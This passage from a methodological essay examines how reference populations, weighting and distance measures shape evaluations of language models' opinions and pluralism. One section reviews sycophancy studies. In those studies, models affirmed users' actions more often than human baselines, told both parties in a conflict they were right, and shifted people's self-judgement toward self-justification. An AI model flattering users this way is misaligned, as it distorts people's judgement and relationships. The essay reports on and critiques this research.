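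Agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

A country's score is the average over questions and people. Across the ten models, agreement was highest with people in Sweden and lowest with people in Bulgaria. The difference was 0.09, a little less than half a step on a question with five options. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, a spread nearly twice as large, so the choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of country.

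The countries close to one model were mostly close to the others too. Replacing Swedes with Bulgarians would therefore lower the scores of all ten models but change their order less.

The gap between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match the whole sample on characteristics such as age, education, income and religion. Agreement was also higher among richer, better educated and less religious respondents, so differences in who lives in each country could have explained the gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, one of the larger changes. Swedes and Bulgarians with similar backgrounds still differ in how much they agree with the models, so an evaluator can't correct for a missing country by balancing age and education.

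In the whole sample, scores differed by about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, by about 0.04 between financially comfortable and struggling people, and by less than 0.01 between men and women. Having too many men in the reference population would therefore affect these scores much less than having few Muslims or few people in financial difficulty.

Even in this study, the effect of choosing a different population depends on the questions. On the full set, a person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individual agreement scores, depending on the model. The researchers repeated the analysis with 21 questions about personal values, each asking how similar the respondent is to an imaginary person. Country then explained much less for most models. Two populations can share abstract values and still disagree about policy, so an evaluator who asked only about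 values could conclude that the choice of country hardly matters.

The main results, including the published gap of 0.09, also leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these questions are about controversial topics or particular institutions, and countries might differ more or less on them than on the other questions.

### Left or right of whom?

An agreement score has no direction, so it shows that the models were further from Bulgarians than from Swedes, but not whether they were to the left or right of either. To measure political lean, an evaluator has to keep the sign of the difference between a model's answers and the reference population's.

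Wightman and colleagues suspect that conservative views explain some of the gaps between groups, because several of their questions are about gender equality and homosexuality, where models tend to support equal rights or refuse to answer. But they don't report signed differences for each country. Other studies of political lean vary the country, but they also vary something else or use politicians instead of the public as the reference.

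*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared nine models with the parties in three national parliaments. In all three, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones. This is good evidence that the models' position among parties is similar across the three countries. It doesn't show how close the models are to voters, because a centre-left model would be close to the public in a country where most people vote for the centre-left. Each parliament also votes on its own proposals, so the questions differ by country.

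*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses members of the public as its reference population, drawing on Pew surveys about religion and social attitudes in 12 Asian countries and territories. The Indian survey finished in 2021 and the East and Southeast Asian ones in 2024, so a difference between a model's scores for India and for East Asia could partly reflect changes in opinion over those three years.

A fairly simple study could fill this gap. The European Social Survey already asks people in 30 countries the same questions, so a researcher could choose the questions with a clear left and right answer and subtract each country's average answer from the model's. The differences would show in which countries the model is left of the public, right of it, or about the same.

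### The same models on different questions

Changing the questions can alter a finding of political bias more than changing the country does. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year. He first gave 66 models Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that candidates fill in before an election, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 real referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every vote in the main version of the test, leaving eight models.

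On Smartvote, the eight models agreed most with parties on the left and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. The correlation between a party's position and the models' agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums, it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in the centre. Between Smartvote and the referendums, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the FDP, a centre-right party, fell by 6. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

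The two tests differ in more than their topics. Smartvote allows four answers and a referendum only two. The models are compared with individual politicians' answers on Smartvote, but with the parties' official recommendations on referendums. They also saw arguments for and against each Smartvote question, but only a short summary of each referendum in the main version of the test. These differences could account for some of the shift. But the models and the six parties stayed the same, so the result is still a strong reason not to describe a model as left-wing on the basis of one questionnaire.

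OvertonBench shows the same problem for pluralism. Its ranking of models changed between political questions and questions about values, even though the same group of Americans rated both.

Barmettler also compared the models' votes with the referendum results, which reflect public opinion more closely than party recommendations do. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of 48 cases, while Grok 4.20 did so in 29. But winning shares ranged from 50.4 to 84.1 percent, so a model could match every result and still vote differently from nearly half of the voters on some proposals. GPT-5.4's high match rate therefore doesn't show that its votes represent the opinions of the Swiss electorate.

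GPT-5.4 may also have memorized the results. Each prompt included the referendum's title and date, and most of the outcomes had been public for years. The model picked the winner in 12 of the 13 votes where the winning share was 55 percent or less, which would be hard to do if it only shared the voters' general outlook. A fairer test would use referendums held after the model's training ended.

### What happens with polls on Reddit and Weibo?

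Social media polls are another way to compare survey opinion with online opinion, because users choose from fixed answers, as in a survey. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, AAAI 2026) collected 7,648 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. It removed advertising, damaged entries, near-duplicates, polls that an automated tool rated as toxic, and polls with 100 votes or fewer. It also kept only questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "not at all threatened" to "very threatened".

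These filters left 1,959 polls. The published total of 3,918 also counts a machine translation of each poll, from English to Chinese or the reverse, so people voted on only half of the polls in that total.

The models had to predict how the votes were split. The researchers gave them information about the platform, for example that 58 percent of Reddit's users were American and 46 percent had been to college. Predictions were scored on a scale based on Wasserstein distance, where 1 is perfect. Spreading the votes evenly over the options scored 0.701, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.892. Repeated samples of the real votes scored 0.972, which is a realistic ceiling. When the researchers removed the information about the platform and the topic, scores fell by about 6 percent on average, so models predict better when they are given information about whose opinions they are predicting.

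Mao and colleagues also tested three models that another team had trained to predict survey answers. On the social media polls, all three scored lower than general-purpose models from the same families:

| Model family | General-purpose score | Survey-tuned score | General-purpose: most popular answer correct | Survey-tuned: most popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
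| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 | 36.9% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 | 36.5% | 37.0% |

The researchers call this a "survey-based specialization pitfall" and attribute it to training on surveys. If they are right, opinions in surveys and on social media differ enough that learning one makes a model worse at the other. But the comparison can't establish that survey training is the cause, because the survey-tuned models started from base models, while the general-purpose versions had been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training helps with the step-by-step reasoning and strict answer format that the task required.

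To separate the explanations, the researchers could test each base model before and after survey tuning and apply the same tuning to the instruction-trained versions. The choice of measure also matters. When the researchers counted only how often a model identified the most popular answer, two of the three survey-tuned models did slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts.

MindVote is more informative about language. Western models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the Reddit polls, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on the Weibo polls. Translating a poll, which keeps the question and votes the same, had little effect on the scores, so language explains little of this gap. The rest could come from differences in the users or in what they ask about, because Reddit and Weibo users voted on different polls.

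The benchmark is a weak test of political bias. Only 7 percent of the polls are about politics, and the toxicity filter was also meant to remove overly controversial subjects. The voters are also self-selected, because they are only those users of each platform who saw a poll and chose to vote.

*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, PopAlign-Bench, which scores whether artificial conversations reproduce 12 features of users' behaviour, such as politeness, brevity and persistence after a misunderstanding. It has sections labelled "Reddit" and "Public", but "Public" refers to two publicly available collections of conversations, MultiWOZ and Wizard of Wikipedia, so the benchmark doesn't supply the missing comparison between a forum and the general population. The paper's own method reduced the average mismatch from 0.234 to 0.177, but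 neither number measures whose opinions a model shares.

### Where the human baseline in sycophancy studies comes from

To judge whether a model is sycophantic, a researcher needs a human baseline, such as how often people would take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The 49 percent figure is a gap in percentage points, and the human rates used to calculate it come from two very different baselines.

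The first baseline covers 3,027 requests for advice, each paired with one human reply. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list where the replies came from:

| Source of the human reply | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Most upvoted comment on r/LifeProTips | 1,847 |
| Most upvoted comment on r/relationships | 983 |
| Best-rated reply on r/advice | 158 |
| Ten professional advice columnists | 39 |

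Nearly 99 percent of the "human" replies are therefore the ones Reddit's voters liked best. If voters reward blunt criticism, this baseline is harsher than the average comment, and it may be even harsher compared with what a friend would say.

GPT-4o then labelled each reply. The main result uses only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected what the user had done. Of the human replies, 369 affirmed and 574 rejected, an affirmation rate of 39 percent. The models averaged 87 percent, 48 points higher. But more than two thirds of the human replies did neither and were excluded, as were 57 to 86 percent of the model replies, depending on the model. The human and model rates are therefore based on different sets of requests.

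Counting every reply shrinks the gap between the models and people from 48 percentage points to 13. People then clearly affirmed the user in about 12 percent of cases and the models in about 25 percent, so the models still affirm users about twice as often. Two of the 11 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, are no longer clearly above the human rate.

The second baseline comes from AITA. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts on which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, taking the top comment as the verdict. The models cleared the writer in 51 percent of these cases, compared with a human baseline of 0 percent. The human baseline is zero because the selection excluded any post whose top comment cleared the writer. Some commenters in the selected threads may well have defended the writer, but a baseline built from the top comment does not count them.

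Selecting posts this way also makes it hard to tell leniency from poor judgement. A model that decided by coin flip would clear the writer in 50 percent of the selected posts and look almost exactly as sycophantic as the average model in the study. On posts where the community had cleared the writer, the same model would condemn the writer half the time and look far too harsh. An evaluator needs both kinds of post to distinguish a lenient model from one with poor judgement.

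Suppose a forum judges the writers of 100 posts, condemning 30 and clearing 70. A model clears 15 of the 30 and 63 of the 70, or 78 in total. The model is 50 percentage points more lenient than the forum on the condemned posts, but only 8 points more lenient over all 100. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the model's overall leniency towards people who bring it conflicts like those on the forum.

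Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, and they report that their AITA result holds when they use online crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline. Few checks change the reference population while keeping the same models and type of task. This one makes it less likely that the models seem lenient only because AITA is unusually harsh. However, the crowdworkers probably did not condemn the writer of every selected post, so the gap between their judgements and the models' should be smaller than 51 points.

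Other comparisons with AITA support the finding for only some models. In the 2025 study by Russo and colleagues, which did not select posts by verdict, models also tended to be more lenient than the commenters, but GPT-3.5 was much harsher in SOCIALGAZE. Leniency towards the writer therefore depends on the model and prompt, and a result from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a related benchmark by Cheng and other researchers, includes a test that needs no human baseline. It presents the same conflict from each side and counts how often a model tells both people they are not in the wrong. The models did this in 48 percent of cases. The choice of reference population cannot explain this result, because the models contradicted themselves.

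The experiments in the *Science* study also depend less on the baseline. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical version of a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. This is evidence that flattery affects people's judgement, regardless of how often people on Reddit flatter each other.

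### Why divided groups can seem better represented

A formula for the distance between a model's answers and a group's answers can favour some groups for reasons unrelated to their opinions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) showed this with 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models answered 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey about facts such as health insurance, income and whether a person has given birth in the past year.

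The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Asking each question with the answers in many different orders and averaging the results cancelled out this tendency. The models' answers were then split almost evenly among the options on nearly every question, including those that nearly all Americans answer the same way. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census results than those of a program that gave every option the same probability.

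A model that always answers 50–50 will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. It is 5 points from a group that splits 55–45 and 30 points from one that splits 80–20. An evaluator might conclude that its training data overrepresented the first group, although the model would answer any question the same way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys, including when they used OpinionQA's measure. The pattern offers a simpler explanation for some early findings about whose opinions models reflected.

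Most models that people use today have the opposite tendency when they answer for themselves, because instruction training concentrates their answers on one option. The groups that seem best represented then change too:

| Model's answers | Distance from a 55–45 group | Distance from an 80–20 group |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100–0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, and found a related trade-off. Instruction training improved predictions when people mostly agreed and made them worse when people were divided. A comparison between a base model and its instruction-trained version can therefore favour either one, depending on how divided the reference population is.

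One way to allow for this is to compare the model with an even split as well as with people. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U an even split over the options, the SimBench score is, in its basic form:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) ÷ TV(P, U))

A score of 0 means the model is no better than an even split, and 100 means a perfect match. A model that answers 60–40 is 0.05 from the 55–45 group, but so is an even split, so the model scores 0. It is 0.20 from the 80–20 group, while an even split is 0.30 away, so it scores 33. The model is closer to the 55–45 group by raw distance, but its higher score for the 80–20 group suggests it has captured more about that group's opinions.

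The basic formula divides by zero when people are evenly split. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average TV(P, U) across the dataset. This makes the scores stable, but every group in a dataset then has the same divisor, so the scores rank the groups exactly as the raw distances do. An evaluator who wants to compare groups should also report each group's distance from an even split.

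Measures that compare a model with individuals can also reward bland answers. On a five-point scale with a fifth of people at each point, an answer of 3 is an average of 1.2 steps from people's answers, while an answer of 1 is 2 steps away. Wightman and colleagues' formula gives the first answer a score of 0.76 and the second 0.60, although each matches only a fifth of the population. The two models with the highest agreement in their study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two that tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that this habit did not account for the main differences between groups. It could still explain part of the difference between models.

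### How opposite errors cancel

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a model that swaps the opinions of two groups. The errors cancel completely because the groups are the same size. In other populations, how much the errors cancel depends on who is in the reference population.

Suppose 48 percent of men and 72 percent of women agree with a statement, and a model agrees 60 percent of the time. The model is 12 points too high for men and 12 points too low for women. The overall result depends on the share of each:

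| Reference population | Share who agree | Model minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Half men, half women | 60% | 0 points |
| Two thirds men, like Reddit's American news audience | 56% | +4 points |
| 60 percent women, like the AITA commenters whose sex is known | 62.4% | −2.4 points |

The same model is unbiased, biased towards agreement or biased towards disagreement, although neither men nor women have changed their minds. If *w* is a group's share of the reference population, *p* its rate of agreement and *m* the model's, the overall bias is:

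Bias = Σ w(m − p), summed over all groups

Taking the size of each gap before adding prevents the cancellation:

Average gap = Σ w|m − p|, summed over all groups

The average gap is 12 points in all three populations, but it still depends on which groups the evaluator chooses. Men and women could match the model while older and younger people did not.

Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. In the European study, average agreement across the ten models seemed lowest for the youngest and oldest generations, but the separate results show that this pattern came from combining models with different age profiles. The average would therefore be of little use to someone choosing a model for older users.

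Errors can also cancel across questions. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 Swiss referendums, rejecting 21 of the 23 proposals that Barmettler classed as progressive and 16 of the 17 he classed as conservative. A score that subtracted conservative votes from progressive ones would put Grok near the political centre, alongside a model that supported half of each kind of proposal.

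## Can weighting repair an unrepresentative reference?

An evaluator who knows that a forum has too many young members can give each of them less weight and each older member more. This weighting corrects the mix of people, but it makes the mix of opinions representative only if the people who took part think like similar people who didn't.

### Weighting a forum sample by age

Suppose 1,000 members of a forum say whether they support a policy. Eighty percent are under 35, and 70 percent of that group support it, compared with 40 percent of the older members. Overall support in the sample is 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 40 = 64 percent. But only 30 percent of the public is under 35.

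The simplest repair is post-stratification. The evaluator divides the sample into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

Weight = group's share of the public ÷ group's share of the sample

Each younger member gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, and each older member gets 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. Weighted support is 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 40 = 49 percent.

Now suppose that the forum's older members are unusual for their age, and that only 25 percent of older people outside the forum support the policy. If very few older people are members, and the younger members are typical of their age group, true support is about 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 25 = 38.5 percent. Weighting has cut the error from 25.5 points to 10.5. Weighting by age can't reveal the remaining error, because the sample contains no older people who stay off the forum.

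Weighting can also increase the error. If 80 percent of older non-members supported the policy, true support would be 77 percent, and the raw figure of 64 percent would be much closer to it than the weighted figure of 49 percent.

Unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. The weighted sample is about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 390 people, by a standard approximation that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights (1,000² ÷ 2,562.5). The margin of error on an evenly split question rises from 3 points to 5. The loss of precision is large because 200 people now carry 70 percent of the total weight.

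Most evaluators who use forums can't get even this far, because few commenters give their age.

### Raking and multilevel models

Weighting by age alone is rarely enough, but each extra trait multiplies the number of groups. Four age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and 50 states make 8,000 groups. A sample of 1,000 people would leave most of them empty, and weighting cannot make up for a group with no respondents.

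Raking avoids this problem by matching one trait at a time. The evaluator adjusts the weights until the sample's ages match the public's, then adjusts them again to match sex. The second adjustment slightly disturbs the match on age, so the evaluator repeats the cycle until every total agrees. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) explains that raking needs only the population total for each trait, but that it ignores combinations of traits and can produce extreme weights.

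The first weakness can hide a large error. Suppose young graduates, young non-graduates, older graduates and older non-graduates each make up a quarter of the public, but their shares of a sample are 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent. Half of the sample is young and half are graduates, as in the public, so raking on age and education changes nothing. If a policy is supported by 80 percent of young non-graduates, 80 percent of older graduates and 40 percent of each of the other two groups, the raked estimate of support is 48 percent, while actual public support is 60 percent.

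Trimming extreme weights makes an estimate more stable but brings back some of the original bias. In the forum example, cutting the older members' weight from 3.5 to 2 would move the estimate from 49 percent back up to 53 percent.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, keeps the detailed groups and uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in each. If a group has only two respondents and both agree, the model doesn't conclude that the whole group agrees. It pulls the estimate towards those of similar groups, and pulls harder when there are fewer respondents. The evaluator then averages the estimates, counting each group by its size in the population:

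Estimate = Σ Nⱼpⱼ ÷ Σ Nⱼ, summed over all groups j

where Nⱼ is the number of people in group j and pⱼ is the model's estimate of the share who agree.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), a paper on polling in Belarus, sets out two assumptions behind MRP. The evaluator must know how many people belong to each group, and the respondents in each group must resemble a random sample of it. The forum example breaks the second assumption. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) emphasises that the traits used to define the groups must also predict opinion. For example, matching a sample on sex does little to correct the results for a question on which men and women agree.

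MRP can also mislead evaluations of steerable pluralism. It pulls estimates for small groups towards those for other groups, which can understate real differences between them. A model that reproduced those differences correctly would then seem to exaggerate them. Wu and Bodhwani accept this kind of pooling for groups with little data but want researchers to state its assumptions.

### How well do these methods work?

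The best-known success for MRP is a set of surveys of Xbox players before the 2012 US presidential election. Xbox players were a poor match for the electorate, but *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) reports that the adjusted results were close to those of standard telephone polls and showed the same sharp fall in Barack Obama's support after the first debate.

Some survey practitioners still hold that a sample people opted into cannot be adjusted well. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) defends the Xbox work against this view, partly because the researchers could correct their estimates using past election results and check them against other sources. This defence is fair for an election poll but weaker for most pluralism evaluations, which have no official count of opinions to check against.

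In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when the cause of the bias is missing from the data. They treated nearly 1.5 million Californian records from a government survey as a complete population, so they knew the right answers. They repeatedly drew large samples in which a person's chance of selection depended mainly on income. They then estimated the share of people with means-tested public health coverage in 281 local areas, using methods that could adjust for age, sex and ethnicity but not income.

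In the typical setting, the overall bias was about 6 points, chosen to match the average error that Pew found in opt-in samples. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but the intervals from two versions of MRP contained it only 32 and 38 percent of the time. When the bias was 19 points, they almost never contained it.

MRP's estimates were still somewhat useful. At typical bias, their average squared error was about the same as that of a statistical model fitted to a separate random sample a tenth of the size. The more serious fault was that the intervals were far too narrow, so an evaluator who relied on them would be confident in wrong answers.

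The most accurate methods in the simulation combined the biased sample with a random sample that had answered the same question, and used those answers to estimate who takes part in the biased sample. At typical levels of bias, the best of these methods had less than a fifth of the squared error of the random sample alone. An evaluator could do the same by asking a probability panel a forum's question. The evaluator could then take the national figure from the panel alone and use the forum mainly to make the estimates for small groups more precise.

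### Why a sample of millions can be worth 400 people

Collecting more comments does not remove this kind of bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted sample average:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question that divides people evenly. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation across the whole population between a person's opinion and whether that person is in the sample. Random selection keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose whether to answer.

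Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have the same average squared error. The answer is approximately:

Effective sample size = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

His example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, report whom they support, and *ρ* has a magnitude of 0.005, roughly what he found for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey. The effective sample size is then 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400.

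A correlation of 0.005 is small but corresponds to a noticeable difference in who responds. In an evenly divided electorate, it would arise if 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters answered and 105 of every 10,000 other voters did. Trump's support would then appear as 47.5 percent instead of 50. The poll would be off by 2.5 points, even though the usual margin of error for 2.3 million people is less than a tenth of a point.

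When the population is very large, the effective sample size also equals *σ*² divided by the squared error. By that measure, the raw forum sample of 1,000 is as accurate as a random sample of about 4 people, and weighting by age raises this to about 21.

Those numbers are not unusually bad. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but the sample still contained too few Trump voters. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people estimated his vote share only as accurately as random samples of 12 to 22 people would. Some respondents didn't vote, which could distort the comparison, but even among people whom records confirmed as voters, the typical error in Trump's state vote share was 12 points.

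No one can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. It can be calculated once the election result is known, and Chooi used the average *ρ* from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures. This reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both elections, but it may not work for other subjects. For example, people who avoid surveys could be unusually likely to vote for Trump and still have ordinary opinions about family duties.

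The formula has also drawn criticism. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) used Meng's framework to examine two huge surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, one of Facebook users and one by the Census Bureau. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias. It adds that the Facebook survey's main purpose was to detect trends, which a biased survey can still do. Similarly, a forum whose bias stays constant can show that opinion has moved over the past year, even though it gives the wrong level of support.

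### Can researchers reweight annotators?

Annotator pools are easier to weight than forums because researchers can ask raters about themselves. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which duplicates the labels of annotators from groups that the pool underrepresents.

Suppose six annotators of type A and three of type B label each post, but the population is half A and half B. The post-stratification weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so the researcher can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each A label then appears once and each B label twice, which gives six of each.

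Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets that people had already labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They used those labels to simulate two types of annotator. Type B was more likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type A was less likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained a small language model on labels from a balanced pool, from two pools with too few B annotators, and from an unbalanced pool corrected by copying B annotators' labels.

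For offensive language, copying reduced the gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of people who had called a tweet offensive to about the size it had with the balanced pool. In the uncorrected pools, the gap grew as the two types moved further apart. Accuracy on the yes/no decision hardly differed between the pools. A pluralism evaluation should therefore test the probabilities, because a model can predict the majority's answer correctly and still poorly estimate how many people disagree.

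Copying helped little with hate speech across all the tweets, probably because few labels were positive. It did help on tweets where 40 to 60 percent of annotators had said yes, which matter most for pluralism.

The simulation is a favourable test for weighting, because annotators differed only in type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only if it uses traits related to the labels, and that real annotators sometimes misreport their traits. In the survey about AI described earlier, most answers from Prolific and the commercial panels still differed significantly after weighting to the census.

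Copying labels also doesn't add annotators. The corrected pool has 12 labels per tweet from nine annotators, and by the approximation used for the forum, it is about as precise as a pool of eight equally weighted annotators. Treating the copies as independent would understate the uncertainty.

The same weights could correct a pool's average rating of a model's answers. They are much less useful for an unweighted Overton test, where a view's prevalence doesn't matter. If the three B annotators never mention a view, giving them more weight won't add it to the standard.

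### How much of the gap is sampling noise?

Even a random reference population gives only an estimate of public opinion, so a model's distance from public opinion is uncertain too. Evaluators often measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which Arletti and colleagues describe as common practice for raked estimates. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, with repeats allowed, then recalculates the weights and the model's distance. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form an interval. If each person gave several answers, the evaluator should draw people rather than single answers, and if commenters influenced one another, the evaluator should draw whole threads.

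A bootstrap can only draw from the people already in the sample. In the forum example, it would give an interval of roughly 44 to 54 percent for weighted support, which excludes the true figure of 38.5 percent. It also can't produce a view that no respondent expressed.

Distances cause another problem because they can't be negative. Suppose a model exactly matches an evenly divided public, but the evaluator has only 60 respondents. Sampling error alone would put the model about 5 points from the sample on average. Resampling adds the same noise again, so the average bootstrapped distance would be about 7 points. The bootstrap interval could therefore suggest that the model differs from the public when it doesn't.

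A human baseline, like those in the fan fiction study and MindVote, gives a more realistic target. To calculate one, the evaluator can set aside some respondents, treat them as if they were a model, and score them against the rest.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, applied this idea to reviews from Goodreads, a site where readers discuss books. For each book, they grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews by topic, then sorted the reviews into five perspectives according to the topics they raised. Another 500 human reviews, held back for comparison, covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives on average. Reviews by five models, all from 2025 or earlier, covered 28.5 to 51.6 percent, depending on the model and prompt.

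Measured coverage depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts topics or perspectives. When asked to write as a range of different people, Gemini 2.5 produced reviews that covered 97.9 percent of the topics human readers raised, but only 33.8 percent of their perspectives, meaning the ways different readers combined those topics.

Unequal sample sizes may explain some of the gap between models and people. Majer and colleagues describe comparing equal numbers of human and generated reviews, but they generated only 100 per book for the full set of books. If they compared those with all 500 held-back reviews, the human sample had an advantage because it was larger. A perspective found in 1 percent of reviews has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 500 reviews, but only a 63 percent chance in 100.

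A human ceiling can also make a low score look better. On OvertonBench's question about gay conversion therapy, three models represented the two large groups but none of the 11 groups that seem to contain one person each. If an evaluator split the participants in half at random and used one half as the standard, it would contain members of both large groups and five or six of the single-person groups. If each single-person view belonged to only one participant, the other half would share only the two large groups' views and cover about 27 percent of the standard, exactly as much as the three models.

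A ceiling estimated from held-out people accounts for chance but not for selection, because those people come from the same source as the reference. For example, two halves of a forum's posters can match each other closely even though both omit everyone who never posts.

### What should an evaluator report?

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting. It includes the kind of pluralism that the researcher claims to measure, the human reference and its sampling frame, how people and models gave their answers, and the measure of distance. For subgroups, they also ask for the number of respondents and the uncertainty. The problems with forums, panels and weights suggest a slightly longer list for the human side:

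| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target population | Whom the conclusion is about, such as all adults in the United States |
| Sampling frame | The list, platform or panel through which people could enter the data |
| Dates | When people answered and when the model did |
| Wording | The exact question and answer options, for both people and the model |
| Exclusions | What the researcher left out and how much, including refusals, "don't know" answers, deleted comments and filtered posts |
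| Weights | The traits used, the source of the population totals, any trimming, and the effective sample size |
| Cell sizes | The number of people behind each group's figure, with an interval |
| Second reference | The same result against at least one other plausible reference population |

The last item can change a conclusion. If a model's answers support the policy in the forum example 50 percent of the time, that is 14 points below the raw forum figure and 1 point above the weighted one. If a probability survey had found the true 38.5 percent, the model would be 11.5 points above it. An evaluator with only the raw forum data would report that the model underrepresents support for the policy, when it actually overrepresents it. Wu and Bodhwani recommend repeating an analysis with other plausible weights, but no weights can add the answers of people outside the forum, so a separate source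 is a stronger check.

If no second source exists, the evaluator can calculate how wrong the weighting assumption would have to be to reverse the result. A model that supports the policy 60 percent of the time is 11 points above the weighted forum figure. If the younger members are typical of their age group, public support would exceed the model's only if more than about 56 percent of older non-members supported the policy, compared with 40 percent of older members. A reader can then judge whether a 16-point difference between older people on and off the forum is plausible.

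## Whose opinions ought to count?

An evaluator who weights a forum sample to match American adults has already decided that American adults are the people whose opinions should count. No survey can confirm that decision, because surveys measure only what people think.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the decision into three choices: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those people think), and aggregation (how to combine their views). Baum writes about AI systems that would take their ethics from society, and he argues that designers cannot stay neutral by deferring to the public. Society has no single view to find. Each combination of the three choices produces a different one, and designers have to choose before the system can learn from anyone. Evaluators face the same problem when they pick a reference population.

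### Who could have standing?

The usual candidate is a country's residents. They live under the same laws and have to settle their disagreements with one another, so when voters ask a chatbot about car-free streets, the range of opinion in their own country is more useful to them than the range abroad. Probability panels also measure this group's opinions well. But one model serves many countries, and if its developer uses a single national standard, many users will get another country's standard.

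Another candidate is the model's users, who read its answers and suffer if they are bad. But this leaves out other people the model affects. In Baum's example, a self-driving car that learned its driving style from its occupants might go faster, which would save them time and leave everyone else with more pollution. Some users also have much more influence than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities.

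A model also affects who uses it. Say a model agrees with a statement 70 percent of the time, and its 100 users are evenly split on it. If half of those who disagree get annoyed and leave, 67 percent of the remaining users agree with the statement. The gap between the model and its users falls from 20 points to about 3, although the model hasn't changed.

The argument for counting everyone affected by a chatbot's answers is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This would include a retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot, because her neighbours may consult one before they vote on changes to her streets. But nobody has a list of everyone affected.

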